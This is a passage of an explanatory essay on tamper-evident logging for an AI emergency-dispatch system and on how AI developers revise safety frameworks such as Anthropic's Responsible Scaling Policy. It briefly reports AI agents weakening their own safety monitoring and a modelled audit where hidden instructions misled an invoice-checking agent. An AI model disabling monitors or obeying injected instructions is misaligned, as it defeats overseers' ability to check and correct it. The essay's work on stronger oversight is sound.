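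An inclusion proof covers only one summary, so the service also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. The company sends the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, and the service combines it with yesterday's root. The result should be today's root. If the company has altered any of the first four entries, it cannot supply a hash that produces today's root.

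*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example of a consistency proof for a log that grows from three entries to seven. The proof contains four hashes: the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, the separate hashes of entries 3 and 4, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 7. A verifier can rebuild the old root from the hashes covering entries 1 to 3, and the new root from all four. A consistency proof never contains more than one hash beyond the number of levels in the tree, so the proof for a log of 2^20 entries has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

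### Two logs for two audiences

The company can still cheat by keeping two logs. One records the score of 30 that the dispatchers saw for the cardiac arrest on the night, while the other, which the company shows to an investigator, records a score of 90. Each log has its own root, valid signatures and correct proofs. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats the checks in their specification, which therefore has to treat each log as a trusted third party.

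The weakness of a split view is that the company can never merge the two logs again. If the service and the investigator compare their summaries even once, the company cannot produce a consistency proof between them, and its signatures on both will be evidence against it. Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who receives a summary to pass it on to auditors immediately. The company could also publish its summaries where everybody reads them.

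People forget to compare the log summaries they receive, so newer designs give the job to witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last summary they signed for a log. When the company publishes a new summary, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is correct. The investigator then rejects any summary without enough countersignatures. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single honest witness can establish that a log only grows, but ruling out a split view takes several.

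The number of signatures required matters because the company can show one version of the log to half the witnesses and a different version to the rest. Rasmus (2025), writing on the mailing list of Sigsum, a public logging project, described a policy under which an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could do this. Seven honest witnesses sign one version, seven sign the other, and the corrupt witness signs both. Each version then has the eight signatures the policy requires.

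If a summary needs signatures from k of n witnesses, a split view requires at least 2k − n corrupt witnesses. A higher k makes cheating harder, but it also lets a smaller number of absent witnesses block new summaries, much as with shared keys.

| Signatures needed from 15 witnesses | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that block a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
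| 12 | 9 | 4 |

Ten looks like a sensible choice if the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small devices held by trusted custodians, and says that it needs more independent organisations. One team is behind all the devices, so a flaw in its design could affect every device at once. The dispatch company could ask the ambulance service, the hospital, the patients' charity, a university and a regulator to be witnesses, and require signatures from four of the five. A split view would then need three corrupt witnesses. If two witnesses are offline, the rankings should continue while somebody finds out why.

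Witnesses don't read the entries, so if the company records a score of 90 for a call that got 30 and shows everyone the same entry, all five will countersign it.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash tree protects only what the company puts into it, so the easiest way to hide a bad decision is to leave it out from the start. The company could send the ranking to the dispatchers' screens without logging it, and every proof would still succeed.

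The screens can close most of this gap by rejecting any ranking that arrives without a signed receipt from the log. The service keeps the receipts and requests an inclusion proof for each one the next day. If the company issued a receipt but dropped the entry, the receipt proves it. Many browsers similarly reject a website's certificate unless at least two public logs have signed for it.

Receipts don't help with a call that the software never ranked, perhaps because the speech-to-text program crashed. The service needs a separate count of calls to detect those. If the telephone exchange put through 1,000 calls on Friday and the log has 996 entries, someone has to account for the four missing entries.

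Ghanem and Al-Bander would require every important record to include three fields about its coverage: whether the observation was complete, what set of cases it came from, and what the recorder left out and why. The company's log for Friday might list its coverage as every call from midnight to midnight except three silent calls and one that the transcription software failed to process. If a record lacks these fields, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that the recorder observed. The company could lie in the fields, but that would be a specific false statement that the exchange's count can expose.

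### False entries

A complete log can still be wrong. Kainan and Hershman point out in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI coding agents do, that signing a statement does not make it true. If the company's software labels each entry "version 7" while version 8 is running, the log will preserve the wrong label.

The remedy is to take as much of each entry as possible from a party with no reason to falsify it. The telephone exchange can supply the time of the call, the dispatcher's screen can send back the score it displayed, and an attestation from a secure chip can confirm which version was running. The doctor can also check a few entries a week against the recordings. Only this last check would reveal errors in the transcript.

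### Entries lost in a crash

An entry can also disappear by accident. Operating systems usually hold new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, because disk writes are slow. If the power fails after the system issues a decision but before the record reaches the disk, the record is lost.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what it costs to wait. The prototype checks each request against a fixed policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt, which states whether the record was already durable when the system replied. These are the results on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

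| When the system replies | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no record | 0.00094 ms | 1.7 million |
| After handing the record to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the computer reports that the record is on disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

Waiting for the disk makes the system about 112 times slower, and extra threads don't help, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The tree adds very little time. Beshane sealed 100,000 records under a signed root in 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took about four microseconds.

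A limit of 242 requests a second would be serious for a busy chatbot company, but the dispatch company handles only about one call every 86 seconds, and nobody in a control room will notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. The company therefore has no good reason to reply before the record is safely stored. Doing so would put few entries at risk in any one crash, but those entries would record the last decisions before something went wrong, which an investigator most wants to see.

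If the disk fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests instead of skipping an entry. That is right for an audit record, but in an ambulance service it leaves dispatchers without rankings. They should already have a tested fallback, and a failed log is a reasonable time to use it.

Beshane acknowledges that the prototype doesn't prove that any model ran, and that it records the model's identity and the time as the caller reports them, without verification. Requests that bypass the prototype leave no record. Someone who controls the signing key could produce a split view, since there are no witnesses. An earlier version of the project came with broader claims, including zero-knowledge proofs, but its released code did not reproduce the performance reported in the paper. Beshane removed the proofs and rebuilt the system around claims that the code could support.

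### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log can be complete, accurate and public without anyone looking at it. The best-documented case comes from Certificate Transparency, the largest test of tamper-evident logging so far.

A website confirms its identity to a browser by presenting a certificate, a signed file issued by a company called a certification authority. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate to the wrong person. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. Under it, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where website owners can look for any they did not request.

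Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for that address between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said that it had been running internal tests and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly.

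Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it operates some of these logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about suspicious certificates.

Cloudflare wrote, "We failed three times." Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had too many certificates for staff to review every alert, and it had not built good enough filters. It had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy. Outsiders then sent two reports through Cloudflare's official channel, on 2 and 3 September, and staff misjudged both. Cloudflare began to investigate only after a report on a public mailing list. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, found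 that three of the certificates were still valid that day.

Once Cloudflare's staff were paying attention, they moved quickly, declaring an incident 35 minutes after their first reply on the mailing list. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. To do so, an attacker would also have had to intercept traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust it by default.

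Cloudflare also called the detection lucky because most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1, unlike browsers, don't require certificates to be logged. A dishonest authority could therefore have kept these certificates out of the logs and still used them. With the logs, Cloudflare had a full list of the certificates within hours, which it could not easily have compiled otherwise. But the logs were no help for eighteen months, because nobody with a reason to care had a workable way to read them.

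Crosby and Wallach pointed out in 2009 that a company can safely tamper with a log entry if it knows nobody will check it. An instruction to "review the log" would probably fail at the dispatch company for the same reason as at Cloudflare, since almost all of the 1,000 daily entries are routine. The reader needs a narrower question, such as which patients arrived in a critical condition after the system had placed their calls below the top urgency band. The hospital's computer could find these cases each morning. There might be two or three a day, few enough for a doctor to review properly. A staged call on a test line every month would show whether anyone still reads the list.

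### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot situations where the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the records must also include details such as the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result.

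Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 does not require tamper evidence. When it starts to apply to dispatch systems in December 2027, a plain file that the company can edit would seem to satisfy it. They also find a similar gap in the UK government's September 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI. The toolkit calls for logs and preserved records but not for protecting them from the organisation that holds them.

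Their grading scheme, which marks an audit by the weakest of its independence, its technology and its evidence, would make the difference visible. Applied to the dispatch company, the marks for evidence would look like this:

| Mark | The company's record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monthly report that the AI system writes about itself | The system |
| 1 | An ordinary log on the company's server | The company |
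| 2 | Signed entries in a hash tree, with outside witnesses | The company, but only before it adds an entry |
| 3 | The same, with entries that a secure chip attests as they arise | Someone who defeats the chip or obtains its maker's keys |

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on each of the three scales for high-risk systems. For safety-critical systems, they would raise the minimum to 3 for evidence and for the auditor's independence. They also want a named person, never an AI system, to sign the final opinion.

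A modelled audit of an AI agent that checks invoices shows why evidence deserves its own mark. The auditor was appointed by a regulator and used entirely separate technology. The auditor caught every duplicate invoice and 86% of the cases where a hidden instruction had misled the agent, but none of the cases where the operator had rewritten the log, because the operator controlled the only records. If an audit starts with a mark of 1 on every scale, improving the auditor or the technology leaves its lowest detection rate at zero, and only better evidence raises it.

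These percentages follow from values the authors chose, so they are an argument rather than a measurement. The model also gives a reason to doubt fixed minimums. An internal team with separate technology and attested records gets only 1 for independence and fails the high-risk standard, yet in the worst case it catches 52% of faults, while an audit that just meets the standard catches 46%. A buyer should therefore ask for all three marks, not only the lowest. But the case for a mark of 2 on evidence doesn't depend on the model, because witnesses and hash trees are cheap and a log that its owner can rewrite is poor evidence in any dispute with that owner.

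### Keeping the recorder out of reach

As AI systems do more software work, they may also gain access to the programs that record their actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The recorder therefore has to be outside the control of the system it records.

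Kainan and Hershman apply tamper-evident logging to coding agents. Companies often put their rules and logging in the software that surrounds the agent, where the agent may be able to interfere with them. One alternative is a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools and copies whatever passes through. It sends the records to a store that the agent cannot reach, and a later checkpoint blocks the release of any code that lacks a valid record. Kainan and Hershman describe this design but do not report running it.

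The company can have a separate machine receive each call ranking from the dispatch software, write the log entry and pass the ranking on to the dispatchers' screens. The software then needs no permission to write to its own log, and a ranking that bypasses that machine never reaches a dispatcher.

### Privacy and the duty to delete

An emergency call may contain a name, an address and the details of a miscarriage or an overdose. European data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and sometimes when the person asks. A log that nobody can alter without detection seems to make deletion impossible.

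The usual solution is for the company to store the recording and transcript in an ordinary database and put only their hashes in the tree. When it later deletes the recording, the hash stays, so the tree remains intact and every other proof still works.

As Beshane warns, a hash alone does not hide something as easy to guess as a telephone number. The company should therefore add a fresh random string to each item before hashing it, as it did with its sealed test plan, and store the string with the recording. Once the company has deleted the string and the recording, nobody can test guesses against the hash. Lawyers may still argue about whether the hash counts as personal data, which is a reason to hash as little personal data as possible.

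The size and timing of entries can also reveal private information. Kao, who designed records for clinical trials, makes every record the same size because an unusually large one may indicate a medical scan or a long set of notes. The time of an entry is harder to disguise. A neighbour who saw an ambulance at 3:14 a.m. can match it to a public entry from 3:09. The company can avoid this by publishing only the hourly summaries and showing individual entries to the service, the hospital and other authorised checkers.

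An audit log can let checkers read only the entries they need. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine encrypts each entry with a different key, which depends partly on the type of entry. A trusted machine can then give a technician the keys to error messages and a doctor the keys to medical details, without letting either of them alter what they read.

Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete the entries themselves under rules everyone agreed to in advance. Each entry carries a label, and each point in the tree summarises the labels below it. The dispatch company could label every entry with the date on which it may delete it. Each point would then hold the latest date beneath it. Once that date passes, the company can remove the whole branch and keep only the hash at the top. An auditor can check from the remaining labels that the company removed nothing early.

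None of these methods determines how long to keep the content, and a hash can confirm that a recording is genuine only if the recording still exists. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for a case like the one in Seattle, where the estate of a woman who died in 2022 was still suing in 2026. The company also has a motive to delete recordings early and cite privacy. It should therefore fix the retention period before any complaint arises, extend it automatically for any call that ends in a death, and leave an encrypted copy of those recordings with the hospital.

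## Changing the rule after it was announced

Before any complaint arises, the dispatch company should decide how long to keep recordings, but it may decide badly. If it picks two years and families then start suing over deaths from four years ago, following the rule means destroying evidence. The rule to hold back any software version that misses more than 2% of life-threatening calls could also do harm. If a new illness made even the best version miss 3%, while dispatchers working without software missed 6%, holding back every version would lead to more deaths.

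Anthropic ran into a milder version of this problem. The first edition of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a full round of capability tests every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this schedule pushed staff towards frequent tests rather than better ones, so the company extended the interval to six months in October 2024. But Anthropic also disclosed at the time that its latest tests had been three days late, so it had missed a deadline before it relaxed the schedule. Outsiders often have to judge changes like this, which have a sensible justification but are also convenient for the company.

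### A price on changing the rule

Kydland and Prescott's flood plain and inflation examples leave out unexpected shocks, which makes a strict rule look better than it is. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) includes them. In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero but small enough that the government would sometimes accept it. Appointing the banker would achieve nothing if there were no penalty, and if overruling were impossible, the banker would do too little to cushion the public from a severe shock.

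Suppose the dispatch company can change its release rule whenever it likes, but must pay $5 million to charity each time. The payment would deter a change worth $3 million to the company, but not one worth $20 million.

| Change the company is considering | Worth to the company | Effect on callers | Does it pay the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grading errors that make the test reject good versions | $3 million | Good | No |
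| Release a failing version in time for a trade fair | $3 million | Bad | No |
| Replace a test that a new illness has made misleading | $20 million | Good | Yes |
| Release a failing version before a rival's launch | $20 million | Bad | Yes |

The fee measures how much the company wants a change, so it has the same effect whether the company has a good reason or a strong temptation. Adjusting the fee does not help. At $25 million it blocks all four changes, and at $2 million it permits all four.

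Justified overruling is easier to recognize in Lohmann's model because the government's temptation to inflate is always the same size. Only a large shock can make overruling the central bank worth the penalty, and the public needs relief from a large shock. An AI developer's temptation to change its rule varies with its rivals' launch dates, so outsiders can infer much less from the size of the gain about whether the change serves the public.

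In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the banker, because after a big shock the banker gives way just enough that the government has no reason to. The hospital doctor might do the same and pass a borderline version, knowing that the company would otherwise pay the $5 million and rewrite the rule. A record with no overrides is therefore weak evidence that a rule held.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a harder case, in which nobody can check the reason for a change. A saver wants to restrict her future spending. She will later learn how badly she needs money, but she will also be tempted to overspend, and nobody else can tell need from temptation. If her bank allows extra withdrawals for hospital bills, she can falsely claim to have one.

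"Commitment vs. Flexibility" shows that the best arrangement for a saver who is tempted to overspend always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions on how her needs vary, the minimum is the only rule, so she chooses freely above it and cannot go below it, whatever needs she claims. Suppose she earns 100 a month. Without temptation, she would save 30 in an ordinary month and 10 in a month with a large bill, but temptation reduces each figure by 10. Requiring her to save 30 every month would cause hardship in the month with the large bill. A minimum of 10 makes her save 10 instead of nothing in that month, but she still saves only 20 in an ordinary one.

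The dispatch company could copy this by keeping some discretion over its limit but ruling out a miss rate above 3% under any circumstances. It can also do better than the saver, because others can check some of its reasons for changing the limit. For example, the doctor can check whether a new illness has made the test misleading.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach the next level of capability and the matching safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

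Anthropic's policy always had a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how this exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could use it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could use it if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

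| Version | In force from | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a general argument for safety replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
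| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers "sophisticated" insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment; regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | A trust gains the power to approve outside reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
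| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, but two that loosened it came just as the rules they changed were starting to matter. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It argued that the main danger was many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

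The other case concerns a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so the change did not spare it that work. But it raised the threshold when it could see a model approaching it, which is the situation pre-commitment is meant for.

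### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with three successes. The ASL-3 requirements had made the company develop better classifiers to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, the ASL-3 standard as a whole had proved feasible, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version. Anthropic also gave three main reasons for abandoning much of the old structure.

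- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study had finished, stronger models were available.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and it had not seen this happen at the federal level in the US.
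- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that meeting the policy's later requirements might take collective action.

All three reflected a worry about competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further argument, that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the rewrite.

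Critics accused Anthropic of letting people think the pause was binding. Its own staff contributed to that impression; in October 2023, researcher Evan Hubinger published a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and did not correct it. The impression probably mattered. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for.

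Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself, and nobody outside the company held a deposit, a key or a veto that would have made it a commitment device. Anthropic can fairly say that the exception was in the text from the start and that it always meant to revise the policy, but in saying so it concedes that it had kept the power to change the rule.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also valued the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead with a model. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without publishing similar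 reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it does not justify Anthropic replacing its old promise with so little. As they point out, the company could have bound itself on matters entirely within its control, regardless of what competitors do. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of safety staff or required the board to approve every model above a certain capability.

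In November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic did slow down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

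Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the company's steps over time. Anthropic's page for the policy, last updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current, and that version requires neither the wait nor the delay. So a company can be cautious without a rule, but its competitors could not have planned around this pause, and Anthropic can end it without breaking the policy.

### Silent revision

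Anthropic announced the biggest change in version 3.0, but developers also make many smaller changes that their announcements leave out. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens.

Zhu collected the public versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers. Seven had published more than one version, and from these Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

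The developer published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The other four pairs all belonged to xAI.

| What the developer's account did | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change, or the type of commitment affected, and gave the direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its type but left out the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
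| Left it out entirely | 118 | 30% |

Silent changes made up 64% of all changes on a strict reading, which counts the last two rows as silent, and 30% on a lenient reading, which counts only the last row.

Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that were "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with the rates of 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. In the next version, it compared the pace with "historical rates" and gave no number. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

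Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 material changes, and the company's account of them did not mention 27. One of those 27 ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict reading, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide changes, since people who write announcements may prefer to talk about what is new.

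The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. A framework can gain many new promises while its old ones get weaker, and counting changes does not show whether the result is safer.

The exact rates of silence are also less certain than they look. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu on which changes developers had announced fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. During an earlier recheck, Zhu moved 84 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", enough to lower the lenient rate by about 21 percentage points.

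The broader findings are better supported. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. In seven of the eight pairs, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings were. Anyone can also check the examples against the published texts.

A few developers replaced a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which made material changes. Two people who downloaded the same version number a month apart could therefore have files containing different promises. Publishing a hash of each version in a public register would expose these replacements at almost no cost.

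Silent changes also undermine safety ratings. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade leading developers. In July 2025 Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while its policy still contained the pause commitment. The institute published another edition in July 2026, after version 3.0 of the policy. Anyone comparing the two editions needs to know which version each panel read. Zhu recommends that raters always name the version they graded and grade again after a revision.

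### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic worried about competitors, so it made some commitments that apply only when rivals behave in certain ways. It sets out three cases in version 3.4. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
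| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In each case, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is good enough. The second case will be rare. If there are five competitors and each has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about every one. The first two cases also do not cover the situation developers are most likely to face, a close race with at least one careless rival.

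*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to loosen its rules if a rival is careless. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and check that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are useful, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

Such a clause can spread one company's low standards to the others, even if it requires them to stay more protective than that company. Suppose three developers each score 80 out of 100 for their safeguards, and each may drop to just above the level of its least careful rival. As long as all three stay at 80, none may lower its safeguards. If a fourth company releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40, the other three may drop to 41.

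### Whether shared thresholds would help

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI labs to agree on these limits.

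OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but companies can compare results only if they use the same text, split it into units in the same way and keep it out of their training data. It is also a poor measure of danger, since a model could get better at predicting text without getting any better at designing a pathogen.

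The proposal does not yet fix the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but it will be true in practice unless someone other than the developers decides when the limits change.

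A shared rule could still solve a problem that a promise by one company cannot. Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back a risky model, with these invented profits in millions of dollars:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | Developer 10, rival 10 | Developer 2, rival 14 |
| **Developer releases** | Developer 14, rival 2 | Developer 5, rival 5 |

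The developer earns more by releasing whatever the rival does, so both release and each earns 5. If only the developer promises to hold back, the rival releases and the developer earns 2. But if each binds itself to hold back as long as the other does, each can earn 10.

A reciprocal promise works only if each side can see what the other is doing. If a developer cheats and is found out, the rival releases too and both get 5. Cheating yields 14 if nobody notices, so its average payoff is below 10 only when the chance of detection is above 44%. Locked chips and outside inspectors could raise that chance.

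Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, but according to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He may have other reasons for starting with a shorter wait, but the difference suggests that the company would accept a wait roughly four to six times as long if its competitors had to accept it too.

Reciprocity removes the fear of falling behind, but not a temptation that the companies share. If both developers would earn 12 by releasing, each would willingly excuse the other from its promise. The people at risk are not parties to the deal, just as callers are not parties to the contract between the dispatch company and the ambulance service. Someone who represents the people at risk needs a say in any change.

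### How to let a rule change

A developer can't foresee every change it will need, but it can fix the procedure for making one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the trust can't veto them. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, so it doesn't have to give the public advance notice.

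A notice period gives outsiders time to object, switch suppliers or warn a regulator. It also makes some rule changes less tempting. Suppose the dispatch company would earn $200,000 a week by releasing a failing version early, for the fifty weeks until a rival catches up. A 90-day notice period would cut the total gain from $10 million to about $7.4 million. It would not stop a company that still wants the $7.4 million and can ignore the objections.

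**Outside consent** is the only one of these designs that can distinguish good reasons from strong temptations, because a person examines the reason for the change. It depends on choosing that person well. The ambulance service would be a poor choice because it may also want the failing version. The doctor and the patients' charity would be better choices, but they may be too cautious, because people will more readily blame them for approving a bad change than for refusing a good one.

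A full list of changes addresses silent revision. For most of its revisions, Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which covered 61 commitments and made five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's written summaries identified only three on the strict reading. But the redline did not show the direction of two of the changes, and a redline would mark almost every line of a complete rewrite like version 3.0. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. California and the European Union require developers to explain revisions, but not to list every change.

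Anthropic handles its public safety goals better in one respect, because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. For example, readers can see that in February 2026 the company set a goal to build, by January 2027, a better way of finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and that it reported finishing in October.

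A rule that can only be tightened can discourage tightening, even though it looks like the safest design. Suppose the dispatch company would gain $4 million in new business by lowering its limit from 2% to 1%, but there is a 20% chance that it will later need to return to 2%. Being unable to return would then cost it $30 million, an expected loss of $6 million, so the company keeps the 2% limit. If it could return with the doctor's consent and a $5 million fee, the expected cost would fall to $1 million and the company would lower the limit.

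Some changes are also hard to classify as stricter or looser. If the company lowers the limit to 1% but replaces the test calls with easier ones, the rule becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu counted mixed changes as weakenings. This is a sensible default for a company too, because otherwise it could hide a loosening behind a small improvement.

The timing of a change matters as much as the procedure. OpenAI rewrote its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and the rewrite overlapped with its decision on whether Astra was Critical. The vague text needed improving, but a company that can rewrite a rule while applying it can make the rule fit the case. A looser version should cover only models whose training starts after it takes effect, and the old version should keep covering the rest.

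The dispatch company could combine these designs so that tightening is easy and loosening is slow.

| Change | Notice | Consent | First applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the limit | None | None | The next version |
| Clarify wording | 14 days | The doctor confirms that nothing has become looser | The next version |
| Replace the test | 30 days | The doctor, after comparing results on the old and new tests | The next version |
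| Loosen the limit, to no more than 3% | 90 days | The doctor and the charity | Versions that the company starts building after the notice ends |
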